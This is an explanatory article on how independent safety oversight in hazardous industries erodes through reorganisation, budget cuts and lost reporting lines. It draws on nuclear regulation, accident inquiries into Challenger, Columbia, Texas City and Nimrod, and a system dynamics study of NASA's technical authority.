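# Detecting the erosion of independent safety oversight within organisations: indicators and regulatory practice

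## What an independent safety function is and when it has eroded

Organisations that run hazardous operations, such as nuclear power stations, chemical plants and airlines, usually employ some people to question decisions on safety grounds. These people and the committees they sit on form an independent safety function, provided they do not answer to the managers who must deliver the electricity, chemicals or flights. Suppose a chemical company has a team of ten engineers who review changes to its plants and report to a safety director on the board. After a reorganisation, the team keeps its name, staff and budget but reports to the operations manager whose changes it reviews. The company has broken no rule and had no accident, and nobody could tell from a staff list that the engineers now depend on that manager for their pay, promotion and access to the board.

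### Line management, safety advice and independent challenge

In most hazardous industries the law makes one organisation, which regulators call the duty-holder, responsible for controlling the hazard. In British nuclear power this is normally the company that holds the site licence. The duty-holder's line management, from shift supervisor to chief executive, is responsible for its output. These managers, rather than a safety department, also carry primary responsibility for safety. Inspectors who follow *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), published by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), check that the roles of safety staff do not remove or replace the responsibility of line managers. If managers could pass safety to a specialist department, they would have less reason to think about it, and the department would soon be judging its own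 decisions.

ONR defines challenging as "to question and require explanation and/or justification" for a decision that could affect nuclear safety. Independent challenge becomes a function when the organisation appoints people to do this in a structured, formal way. An operator who objects to a decision in a meeting is challenging it in the everyday sense, and ONR wants a culture in which operators do so, but the operator has not been appointed to this role and cannot insist on an answer.

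Independence means freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. ONR accepts that a challenger is independent when they have no direct line management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in developing the idea. The last condition excludes some people who appear independent on an organisation chart. For example, an engineer who helped to design a modification cannot independently challenge it, even if she works in another department.

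Safety advice is expert help for people making a decision. Advisers often share responsibility for the activity or have a stake in it, and ONR does not treat this as a defect. A manager planning a repair in a radioactive area needs a radiation specialist who knows the plant and wants the repair to succeed.

ONR nevertheless wants the people who advise line managers to be clearly separate from those who challenge them, which it says may require separate teams. It regards advice and challenge as two barriers against bad decisions. Sound early advice leaves fewer mistakes for challenge to catch. If the same engineer provides both, one mistaken assumption can pass through both barriers, and she has to find fault with a plan she helped write. ONR therefore wants challenge to deliberately duplicate existing checks.

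Challengers who stay out of a project know less about it than the people who worked on it, so ONR requires them to be knowledgeable in their own right. It also allows people to combine challenge with another job, as long as in the challenging role they report to someone who is not responsible for delivering the outcome. Without this allowance, small organisations with few specialists could hardly provide independent challenge.

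### The three lines model

Many companies outside the nuclear industry call a similar division of labour the "three lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current version of the model in 2020. Line managers are the first line, and they deliver products and services and manage the risks of doing so. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they support, monitor and challenge the line managers. Internal audit is the third line, and it gives the board an independent judgement of how well everyone else manages risk. The IIA intends these as roles rather than departments, so one person may manage an operation and also hold a risk role.

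Under the model, risk and compliance staff are "never fully independent from management", in the IIA's words, whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board gains some independence but remains part of management. The distinction depends on what the person decides. According to the IIA's companion explainer, *The Three Lines Model*, risk staff who only monitor and report are in effect doing the work of auditors, while those who set limits and write policy are making management decisions.

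British nuclear companies place their oversight teams nearer to internal audit than to compliance. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a good-practice guide from the industry's senior safety executives, says that such a team usually supplies at least part of the most independent assurance a board receives, and that it also checks the less independent functions. The teams do not fit the IIA's model exactly, however. ONR looks for arrangements under which the oversight team must agree before a plant returns to service, and the IIA would probably class that agreement as a management decision, which auditors must not take. ONR in effect accepts that the team will have a stake in the decision, because a team that can hold up a restart has more influence over safety than one that can only write reports.

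### Freedom from cost and schedule

American nuclear regulation addresses independence through quality assurance, the planned checks that give confidence that a plant's safety equipment will work. This is narrower than ONR's concept of challenge, which extends to boardroom decisions. The federal quality assurance criteria for nuclear plants date from 1970 and are now enforced by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as *Appendix B to Part 50* of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under Criterion I, quality staff must have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, start or recommend solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management high enough to give them that freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for the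 programme at a given location must also have direct access to the managers needed to make it work.

The NRC does not prescribe an organisation chart, because plants differ in size and activity. It regulates the effect of the structure instead. An inspector reviewing a reorganisation like the chemical company's would therefore have to look beyond the chart and judge whether staff who report to an operations manager can still resist that manager's deadlines.

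In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed a shorter, voluntary alternative to Appendix B for plants that repeat a design already in operation. The new Appendix T would require "sufficient authority and freedom from line management" for independent assessment teams. It omits Appendix B's wording on cost and schedule and its requirement of direct access to management. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) judged in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that Appendix T is an adequate substitute for Appendix B at repeat-design plants, and reported the NRC staff's view that the new text supports every attribute of quality in the old one.

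Pressure over cost and schedule usually comes through line managers, so a safety function that is independent of them is protected from most of it. That independence may not protect it from pressure from a finance department or an owner. The proposal was still pending in October 2026, when the NRC finalised a different rule. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described that rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the same executive order.

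Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their nearest equivalents to an independent safety function are board safety committees, internal groups that review a model's risks before its release, and any officer responsible for holding the company to its published safety commitments. Teams that research or build safeguards are mostly closer to safety advice, because they share responsibility for the product.

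### What a safety function can lose

British regulators, American regulators and auditors word their requirements differently, but they protect much the same things. Four of them can be lost separately:

- Authority is the power to make line managers answer. A team that has it chooses what to examine, gets a formal response when it raises a concern, and can advise managers to stop work.
- Resources are the people, skills, money and time that checking takes. They count only in proportion to the work. ONR asks for staffing that matches the size, complexity and hazards of the organisation, so a team of ten that could keep up with five projects has lost resources once the company runs fifteen.
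- Access to the top is a route to the board, or to the most senior safety director, that line managers cannot close. The Safety Directors Forum recommends a way to escalate concerns outside the function's own management chain. The IIA wants the head of internal audit to be able to meet the board with no managers in the room.
- Information is sight of what is going on, early enough to matter. Members of an oversight team should be able to go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything they need, in the Forum's account, and any area that is off limits needs formal approval at the level that approved the team's mandate.

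Independence depends on who controls the four items, so it is not a fifth. In the opening example, the operations manager gained control of the engineers' access to the board on the first day. The engineers' authority began to weaken when they first thought about their next appraisal. Their budget was unchanged, but a different person would now set the next one.

### Erosion and its neighbours

A safety function has eroded when it has lost authority, resources, information or access to the organisation's leaders. A young company whose two safety reviewers have never met the board has a weak and perhaps dangerous safety function, but not an eroded one. An inspector can establish weakness by comparing the function with a standard such as ONR's guide, but to establish erosion the inspector must know what the function used to be like. Where nobody recorded that, an outsider may be unable to tell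 whether a weak function has eroded or was always weak.

Under this definition, cutting an oversight team from forty people to thirty erodes it even if thirty would satisfy any regulator. The exception is when the team's work has shrunk too, as it does when a site permanently closes a reactor. A finding of erosion therefore justifies closer investigation but does not prove that the operation has become unsafe.

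Poor safety culture is a wider problem than eroded oversight because it concerns everyone in the organisation. ONR's "challenge culture" requires all employees to be ready, willing and able to give and receive challenge. A plant can have either problem without the other, as when operators are candid but the oversight team has lost half its budget. Each affects the other over time, and the Safety Directors Forum holds that the success of an oversight function depends directly on how much the directors want to be challenged. Distinguishing the two still helps with detection, because inspectors can check records of budgets, posts and reporting lines, but have to judge culture largely from how people behave in front of them.

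Regulatory capture happens outside the organisation, when a public regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can occur without any erosion of companies' own safety functions, and vice versa. The two are still connected. ONR says that confidence in a company's internal challenge helps it to target its resources, and the Forum presents effective oversight as allowing regulators to stand back from detailed, task-level activities. If the internal function then erodes unnoticed, the public may lose both that protection and some of the regulator's attention.

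An independent safety function can erode through loss of resources alone. A team may still report directly to the board but have no staff, because the company froze recruitment and the last reviewer resigned. The organisation chart would not show this. If the company put the post on the chart but never filled it, the function was weak from the start rather than eroded.

A well-staffed team that nobody consults is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether its job is to advise or to challenge. If managers stop consulting their advisers, decisions may get worse, but independent challenge is as strong as before. ONR expects a challenge team to have the authority to act wherever and whenever it sees fit, so it should not need an invitation. If such a team used to step in uninvited, or managers used to need its agreement, and neither is true any longer, it has lost authority, though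 its headcount and budget would still look healthy. It has probably lost information too, because decisions now reach it late or never.

An independent safety function has not eroded when a respected head of safety leaves and an equal takes over with the same staff, powers, access and information, even if the departure causes alarm. A successor who is equal on paper still needs checking, because ONR asks that safety staff have the "status and gravitas" to give authoritative views, and some of the predecessor's authority may have been personal. If the predecessor resigned over a lost budget, that suggests the function had already eroded.

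### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before risk has risen much, while a lagging indicator changes only after risk has risen or harm has occurred. Accident counts are lagging indicators, as are some of the signs that the Safety Directors Forum lists for a less effective oversight function, such as worsening organisational performance and growing attention from regulators. Unfilled posts in a safety team, or formal concerns that managers leave unanswered for months, can in principle be leading indicators, because they appear while the plant is still running safely. Whether an indicator is leading depends on what it is used to predict. An unfilled post may precede an accident by years, but it cannot give advance warning of erosion because it is already an instance of it.

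## How reorganisation, budget cuts and lost reporting lines weaken it

When managers cut costs, shorten a chain of command or absorb a merger, safety staff often lose authority, colleagues or information as a side effect. Inquiries into four disasters describe how this happened at NASA (twice), at a BP refinery in Texas and in Britain's Ministry of Defence. Because the inquiries worked backwards from disasters, they are better evidence of how a safety function weakens than of how often a weakened one leads to an accident.

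### Reporting to the managers being checked

When a safety engineer works for the manager whose equipment she checks, she loses some of his goodwill each time she objects, so she objects only in the clearest cases. Because he hears few objections, he sees little reason to invite her to meetings. She then learns of decisions late and has less information to support an objection, and eventually nobody notices that she is absent from the meetings.

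The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found NASA at that last stage in 1986. It was investigating the loss of the shuttle and its seven crew that January, after the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket failed. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the commission was surprised that witnesses had testified for many hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference between NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, on the day before the launch. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

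The commission attributed this silence partly to how NASA organised its safety staff. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer in Washington had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

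These offices missed a pattern they existed to find. During the shuttle's first nine flights, NASA found one O-ring problem in joints of the type that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the commission that it would have been obvious if his staff had assembled the data properly.

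However, the chapter does not describe any supervisor overruling or punishing a safety engineer. The commission inferred the lack of independence from the organisational structure, and some of the failures had other causes. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its project offices to report flight safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The safety director at Johnson Space Center had submitted that change himself, and later said the old requirements were unproductive once the shuttle was in routine operation. NASA declared the shuttle operational in 1982 and apparently expected to need less safety work, so Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose. The commission listed staff cuts first among its findings and reporting lines second.

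### Depending on the programme for money

The Rogers Commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own workforce and direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office in July 1986 but withheld the direct authority, and safety staff at the space centres still depended on the centres and their programmes for funding. In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA never centralised the funding. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven, after foam from its fuel tank had struck the wing during launch.

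Chapter 7 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how money can undermine a safety function whatever its reporting line. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, decided how much it needed, and could buy less when its budget tightened. The board observed that the programmes were sustaining "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The safety organisations struggled to predict what the programme would want and could not do their own detailed analyses, so they relied on the programme's engineers for the facts. In meetings, they could either endorse the programme's analysis or dispute it with people who nearly always had "more information and analytic capability".

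NASA's formal safety arrangements were stronger in 2003 than in 1986. Safety staff now sat on both the team that assessed the foam strike on Columbia and the team that managed the mission, but they were "largely silent" on both. They did not intervene when engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, even though the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater could properly represent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed their silence to a lack of capability and resources independent of the shuttle programme.

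The funding arrangement was a weakness but not a case of erosion, because NASA's safety offices had never been financially independent. Since the 1960s, their funding had been linked to the programmes they oversaw, including during the Apollo moon landings, whose safety procedures the Rogers Commission held up as a model. By 2003, oversight had eroded because workforce cuts had removed experienced staff and the programme had cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Kennedy had also assigned its safety staff to the directorate that prepared the shuttle for flight, much the same arrangement that the Rogers Commission had criticised there 17 years earlier.

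The board found two further ways to lose independence, one of which was dual roles. A single official at Johnson held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so NASA was asking him to independently assess his own activities. ONR allows people to combine challenge with another job, but not to challenge work they took part in, so its allowance would not cover him.

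The other was outsourcing. In 1996 NASA began to hand shuttle operations to one contractor, United Space Alliance, and moved from what it called "oversight" to "insight", which meant that its staff inspected less of the work themselves and relied more on reviews and metrics. Experienced engineers changed jobs, less experienced ones took over managing the contract, and NASA came to depend on the contractor to find problems in the contractor's own work. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) describes a similar loss of oversight at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary, which had contracted out the cleaning of its fuel. The plant's reactor staff neither developed nor approved the cleaning procedures, and in April 2003 all 30 fuel assemblies in the cleaning tank overheated and were seriously damaged.

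### Budget cuts and turnover

A company sets an overall cost target and gives each site a percentage to cut. Site managers look for savings that will not interrupt this year's production, so they cut training, inspection, maintenance and safety staff. The plant keeps running, and the reduced budget becomes the starting point for the next round of cuts. By then fewer people remain to object, and those who stayed have seen earlier objections fail.

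BP's Texas City refinery had been through more than a decade of such savings by 23 March 2005, when an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the history of the cuts, drawing largely on BP's 2002 analysis of why the refinery's performance had deteriorated.

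| Period | Spending at Texas City | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Fixed costs | 52% |
| 1992–2000 | Capital spending | 84% |
| 1992–2002 | Capital spending on safe operation, health and environment | 78% |
| 1998–1999 | Fixed cash costs, adjusted for inflation | 23.2% |
| 1998–1999 | Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance | 45% |

The American oil company Amoco owned the Texas City refinery for most of the 1990s and made the earlier cuts. After Amoco merged with BP, BP's group chief executive announced in 1999 that business units should cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. Texas City came close to the target within a year. Its managers' cuts included inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills, safety committee meetings and the central training organisation. The head of another BP refinery considered a 25% cut unsafe after so many earlier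 ones and refused to make it in full. Texas City's managers aimed to cut maintenance spending by 25% in 2004, and late that year BP's refining executives issued a 25% budget "challenge" for 2005, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*.

The merger also broke up the safety function. Amoco's central group for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases) had reported to a senior vice president. BP dispersed the group's work among its business segments and replaced the formal structure with voluntary committees. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, quoted by the Chemical Safety Board, concluded that this left "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence over strategic decisions. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw the safety review of 1,500 to 2,000 plant changes a year, or 300 to 400 each,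 on top of audits and hazard studies. The reviews generally left out budget cuts and changes to the management structure. BP's 2002 analysis found that people at the refinery had learned "to accept cost reductions without challenge".

It is hard to say how much the weakened safety function contributed to the explosion, because the same cuts also damaged the plant directly. Managers knew before the restart that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the tower were not working properly, but nobody repaired them. Better-funded line managers might have fixed all three without any independent challenge. BP did not accept the broader claim that budget cuts contributed to the explosion. A spokesman told EHS Today (*CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*) that the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause.

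Turnover can do similar damage without appearing in a budget or staffing table, since every post may stay filled while experienced people leave. The clearest example is Columbia. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, had recently moved responsibility for the Crater model from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In an October 2002 risk assessment, the shuttle programme itself predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers ran the analysis without guidance from California, and neither they nor NASA's managers asked their more experienced colleagues for help.

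### Reorganisation that blurs who is responsible

Large engineering organisations can group people by function or by project. In a functional structure, safety specialists have their own chain of command across all products. In a project structure, each team looks after one product, and its leader is responsible for cost, schedule and safety. Safety standards then depend on people outside the projects who check every project. If a reorganisation introduces a project structure and removes these checkers, each project leader is left to check their own work, and others may assume that someone above the leader is still checking it.

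Britain's Ministry of Defence made this kind of change after its 1998 Strategic Defence Review. On 2 September 2006 a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examines the wider causes and covers the reorganisation in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*.

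In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force. The head of the new organisation set it a "Strategic Goal" of cutting output costs by 20% by 2005–06. About 100 project teams took over managing individual types of equipment, and the ministry removed intermediate layers of management that had audited and checked such work. More changes followed before people had adjusted to these. In 2002 the ministry accepted advice from the consultants McKinsey to cut the organisation's workforce by 20–40%, and launched new restructuring programmes in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought that moving from functions to projects called for more checks and balances, but found that the ministry had provided fewer.

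Haddon-Cave listed ten parts of the system for keeping aircraft safe to fly that the ministry removed or weakened in these years. They included the post of Chief Engineer RAF, full airworthiness audits, and a tier of senior officers in the chain through which the ministry delegated responsibility for airworthiness. George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the tier above him disappeared. His team was responsible at the time for the Nimrod's safety case, which was meant to show that the aircraft's risks were under control but missed those that led to the fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that the savings and reorganisations had distracted Baber, and that too few people were overseeing his team. Baber's testimony is first-hand, but he was facing personal criticism and had a reason to blame his superiors.

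In July 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned the ministry of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and steady or rising demands on the Nimrod fleet. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave counted the inspectorate's later disappearance among the ten losses.

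The Nimrod Review called the organisational failures a "significant causal factor" in the loss of the aircraft. Over the same years, however, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan demanded far more of the Nimrods than planners had assumed in 1998, and delays to a replacement kept aircraft already about 30 years old in service longer. The review treats these pressures as making the cuts more dangerous, which is plausible, but a single case cannot show what the cuts would have done without the wars.

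### Testing the causal claim

Accident inquiries rarely examine organisations that made the same cuts but had no accident, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much the cuts raised the risk. Suppose 1,000 companies run similar plants, ten have a major accident, and inquiries find deep cuts to the safety function at eight of the ten. The ten inquiry reports could be identical whether 800 or 200 of the 1,000 companies had made such cuts. If 800 had, the chance of an accident was 1% both with and without the cuts. If 200 had, it was 4% with the cuts and 0.25% without them, a sixteenfold difference.

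Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, cites two reviews, one of 12 accidents and incidents and one of 16, that both found weak oversight among the common factors. Such reviews give inspectors a sensible list of things to look for, but including more accidents does not show how common the same weaknesses are elsewhere. Tait and Whitehead conclude that the six accidents they studied have one thing in common, a failure to manage organisational change. They had set out to examine accidents in which organisations had lost capability, so the pattern partly reflects how they chose the cases.

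The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly answered the objection by comparing NASA with three programmes that had largely avoided accidents. Naval Reactors runs nuclear propulsion for the US Navy, and SUBSAFE protects the Navy's submarines against flooding. In both, the people who set technical requirements and grant exceptions have authority and funding separate from the programme managers'. The third, the Aerospace Corporation, verifies independently, and without pressure over cost or schedule, that US Air Force rockets are ready for launch. The board reported that nuclear-powered warships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It put the probability of failure at 2.9% for launches involving the Aerospace Corporation, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Partly on this evidence, it recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority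 funded directly by headquarters.

The comparison supports the board's argument but does not prove it. The board chose the three programmes because they had succeeded, so it may have missed organisations with equally independent safety staff that still had accidents. A naval reactor and a space shuttle also carry very different risks. The launch figures are a fairer test because both groups were launching rockets, but they come from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and commercial rockets may have differed in design, maturity or budget. All three comparisons also involve organisations that had independence, so they do not test the effect of losing it.

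NASA's safety offices depended on programme money during Apollo and during every successful shuttle flight between Challenger and Columbia, so financial dependence cannot cause a disaster by itself. It may matter mainly when budgets are falling and schedules are tight, as they were before Columbia, because a programme then has the most reason to buy less safety work and a safety engineer has the most to lose by objecting.

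BP's refineries could provide a better test. They all received the 25% target in 1999, and some of their leaders resisted it while Texas City nearly met it. Researchers could compare the later accident records of refineries that cut deeply with those of refineries that did not, adjusting for the condition each was in beforehand. The adjustment would be especially important for Texas City, which had already been through years of cuts under Amoco.

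Hindsight is a separate difficulty, because once investigators know that foam destroyed a shuttle, earlier worries about foam seem obvious, as does who should have raised them. The Columbia board was aware of this and heard from David Woods of Ohio State University, a specialist on hindsight bias. The best protection is evidence written down before the accident, and all four inquiries rely heavily on it. Auditors criticised NASA's safety funding in 1990, 13 years before Columbia, and in 1999 an independent team warned that the desire to cut costs was eroding the shuttle programme's management of risk. The RAF's inspectors issued their warning eight years before the Nimrod fire.

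The record of early warnings is also subject to selection bias, because investigators search the files for the ones that came true. Warnings at organisations that never had an accident mostly stay in the files, since nobody has to explain them. Some reassurances were wrong too. In November 1996, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the outsourcing of shuttle operations and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks.

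Later accounts that agree with an inquiry do not always add evidence either, because accounts that draw on the same testimony are not fully independent sources. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, notes that journalists and academics writing about Challenger relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mainly added analysis that confirmed the Commission's thesis about bad communication.

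The inquiries are most reliable on the losses themselves, because budgets, organisation charts and minutes record them. They can also show, less certainly, how a loss affected a particular decision, as when NASA's safety staff had no analysis of their own with which to challenge the programme's. Whether an intact safety function would have prevented the accident is a matter of judgement, and the Rogers Commission said only that the Challenger accident "might have been avoided" with a properly functioning safety programme. A regulator cannot learn from any of the four inquiries how large a cut is safe.

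An Australian Royal Commission was more cautious still after an explosion killed two workers at Esso's Longford gas plant in September 1998. Esso had moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne in 1992 and reduced supervision in 1993 without doing the risk assessment that its own safety system required. The Commission called the link between the missing assessment and the accident "hard to evaluate", in a passage reproduced in Human Factors 101's *Organisational change*. But it concluded that an assessment might have exposed important weaknesses in the operators' knowledge, training and procedures, which Esso could have corrected whether or not they would ever have caused an explosion.

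## Why the weakening is hard to see from the safety record

Major accidents are so rare that an organisation can lose much of its protection against them and still go for years without one. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year, and cuts to its safety function double that to 2%. The chance of five years without a major accident falls only from about 95% (0.99⁵) to about 90% (0.98⁵), so five clean years are weak evidence that the risk has not doubled. A director who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 49% after those five years.

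Waiting longer helps little. The plant would need about 227 clean years before its record favoured the lower risk by ten to one. An accident would be stronger evidence than a clean year, but it is only twice as likely at the higher risk, and it comes too late to serve as a warning. A regulator with 100 such plants could expect about five accidents in five years if they all had the lower risk, and ten if they all had the higher one. The regulator might notice that difference. If only one plant had eroded, the expected total would rise from 5 to 5.05.

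The calculation also assumes that risk doubles on the day of the cuts, which makes a clean record look more informative than it is. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, argue that inertia usually keeps risk low for a time after an organisation reduces its oversight. A plant with sound equipment and experienced operators does not become dangerous as soon as its inspections lapse, so its record would probably stay clean for the first few years with or without the cuts.

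Minor incidents are frequent enough to show a trend, but the number recorded depends on how willing people are to report them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots who reported near-collisions immunity from prosecution, the number of reports tripled, and after it withdrew the immunity they fell to a sixth. Marais and Leveson warn of a similar distortion when companies reward the workers with the fewest reported incidents. Erosion of oversight can make the figures even more misleading, because a smaller safety team finds fewer incidents and the record may therefore appear to improve.

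### How clean years justify further cuts

Years without accidents can also erode oversight, through a feedback loop that Marais and Leveson call complacency. An organisation with frequent accidents tightens its oversight until accidents become rare, and the oversight then looks excessive and expensive. Managers reduce it when budgets are short, and because no accident follows immediately, they feel free to reduce it again. When accidents return, few people connect them with cuts made years earlier.

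An organisation can repeat this loop several times without a major accident. Suppose the plant in the opening example makes a round of cuts at the start of every five-year period, and each round doubles the annual risk of a major accident, from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8%. After 15 years the annual risk is eight times its original level, but there is still a 49% chance that the plant has had no major accident. If it has had none, its managers could cite the first three rounds of cuts to argue for a fourth.

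In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the wider process, in which people in different parts of an organisation each adapt their work to local pressures such as cost and workload, and together move the operation towards the boundary of safe behaviour without intending to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal because earlier departures did no harm. NASA's engineers and managers did this with damaged O-rings.

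Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) object in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA’s Safety Culture* that Vaughan's theory oversimplifies the engineering problem and offers little practical guidance. They were promoting their own method, so they had a reason to stress the shortcomings of Vaughan's theory. But they agree that people inside a culture struggle to see it drifting, and that such problems are "very clear in retrospect, but hard to see when they are emerging".

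Marais and Leveson suggest two defences against complacency. One is to tie safety goals to an external standard, such as a regulator's minimum, so that nobody can lower them quietly. The other is to monitor risk continuously and set the level of oversight by its long-term trend. The second defence needs a measure of risk that changes before accidents happen. In 2005 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a computer simulation of NASA to look for one.

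### Simulating NASA's Independent Technical Authority

NASA created the Independent Technical Authority in response to the Columbia board's recommendation. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders approved a system's technical requirements and any changes to them. Their budgets and management chain were separate from the programmes'. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also had jobs on the projects. NASA planned to assess the new body and asked the MIT group which measures to use.

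Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) presented a system dynamics model in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. In such a model, variables affect one another over simulated time through feedback loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when success raises expectations. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. Delays between cause and effect can make the system unstable.

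The group had started with a simple diagram of the years before Columbia. In one reinforcing loop, the shuttle programme met its launch targets, which raised expectations and increased the pressure to launch more. A balancing loop represented the limits to how long this could continue. Budget cuts and launch pressure reduced safety work. In a further loop, fixing problems made people complacent, which also reduced safety work. When the group ran this as a simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles, increasing gradually and unnoticed while the programme appeared safe. Dulac and colleagues concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems highly successful.

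The full model had nine sub-models, which the group built and tested separately before connecting them:

- the level of risk
- the ageing and maintenance of the shuttles
- the launch rate
- managers' perception of success
- the resources allocated to safety
- the knowledge, skills and number of safety staff
- the amount and quality of safety work
- learning from incidents
- the Independent Technical Authority itself

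Alongside the simulation, the group analysed how the Authority could fail. It might approve unsafe decisions, block safe ones, take too long, or decide well but have no effect on what NASA built and flew. The group counted needless blocking and delay as failures partly because they would reduce support for the Authority within NASA. It applied the four types of failure to each part of the organisation and listed 250 risks. About 75% of these corresponded to variables in the model, so the group could rank those risks by how much they varied between simulations.

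Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the Authority by up to 30% either way. Each run covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years. In every run, the Authority's effectiveness and credibility rose quickly at first. In more than 75% of runs, they then declined slowly as success led to complacency and managers moved resources to more urgent work, but they settled at a level that kept risk low for a long period.

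In the remaining runs, the Authority collapsed after its early rise. It lacked the resources, staff or support to have a lasting effect, and as its credibility fell, it became less able to reduce risk. Serious accidents followed and NASA put more resources into safety analysis, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use them. They and the safety staff were overwhelmed by safety problems and issued many waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

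The 75% figure depends on the starting values the group chose and on the 30% range, so it is not an estimate of the real Authority's chance of success. A less favourable starting point could have produced more collapses. The model also does not predict when accidents will happen. Even the successful runs have a serious accident near the end, but *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) explains that the modellers inserted it.

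### Which indicators moved early

In the simulation, waivers accumulated as risk grew, but the accumulation became noticeable only once risk was already rising rapidly, so Dulac and colleagues considered it a lagging indicator. A count of waivers would also have been hard to interpret at the real NASA. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, and that its most critical components numbered just over 4,000.

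The number of problems under investigation by the Authority responded sooner, because investigation was a bottleneck. When more problems arrived, staff at first kept up by investigating faster. If the number kept rising, they cut corners, their corrective actions became less effective, and more problems came back. For example, if a team can properly close 20 investigations a month and 22 arrive, its backlog grows by two a month, and hasty work then adds to the number arriving. The trusted agents were especially prone to overload because they also had project work to do. Dulac and colleagues saw the bottleneck as a reason to spread technical decisions among more people.

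How early a warning this gives is debatable. The 2007 account by Dulac, Owens and colleagues says that investigations increase "at the same time as technical risk", but still calls them a promising leading indicator. A low number of investigations is also ambiguous, because the warrant holders may not be hearing about problems. The 2005 paper therefore suggests checking the number against an independent source, such as NASA's database of reported problems, and says that NASA would probably need several complementary measures.

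The Authority's own effectiveness and credibility may have been the best early indicator. In the simulation, they were closely correlated with the point at which risk began to climb. Nobody can measure credibility directly, so Dulac and colleagues looked for substitutes and judged that one of the most promising was the continuing ability to recruit the "best of the best". Employees know which jobs carry prestige and influence. If strong engineers stop applying to be warrant holders, or leave soon after they start, they may have noticed a loss of authority that doesn't appear on the organisation chart. NASA could track applications, turnover and the quality of recruits, and act before risk rose quickly.

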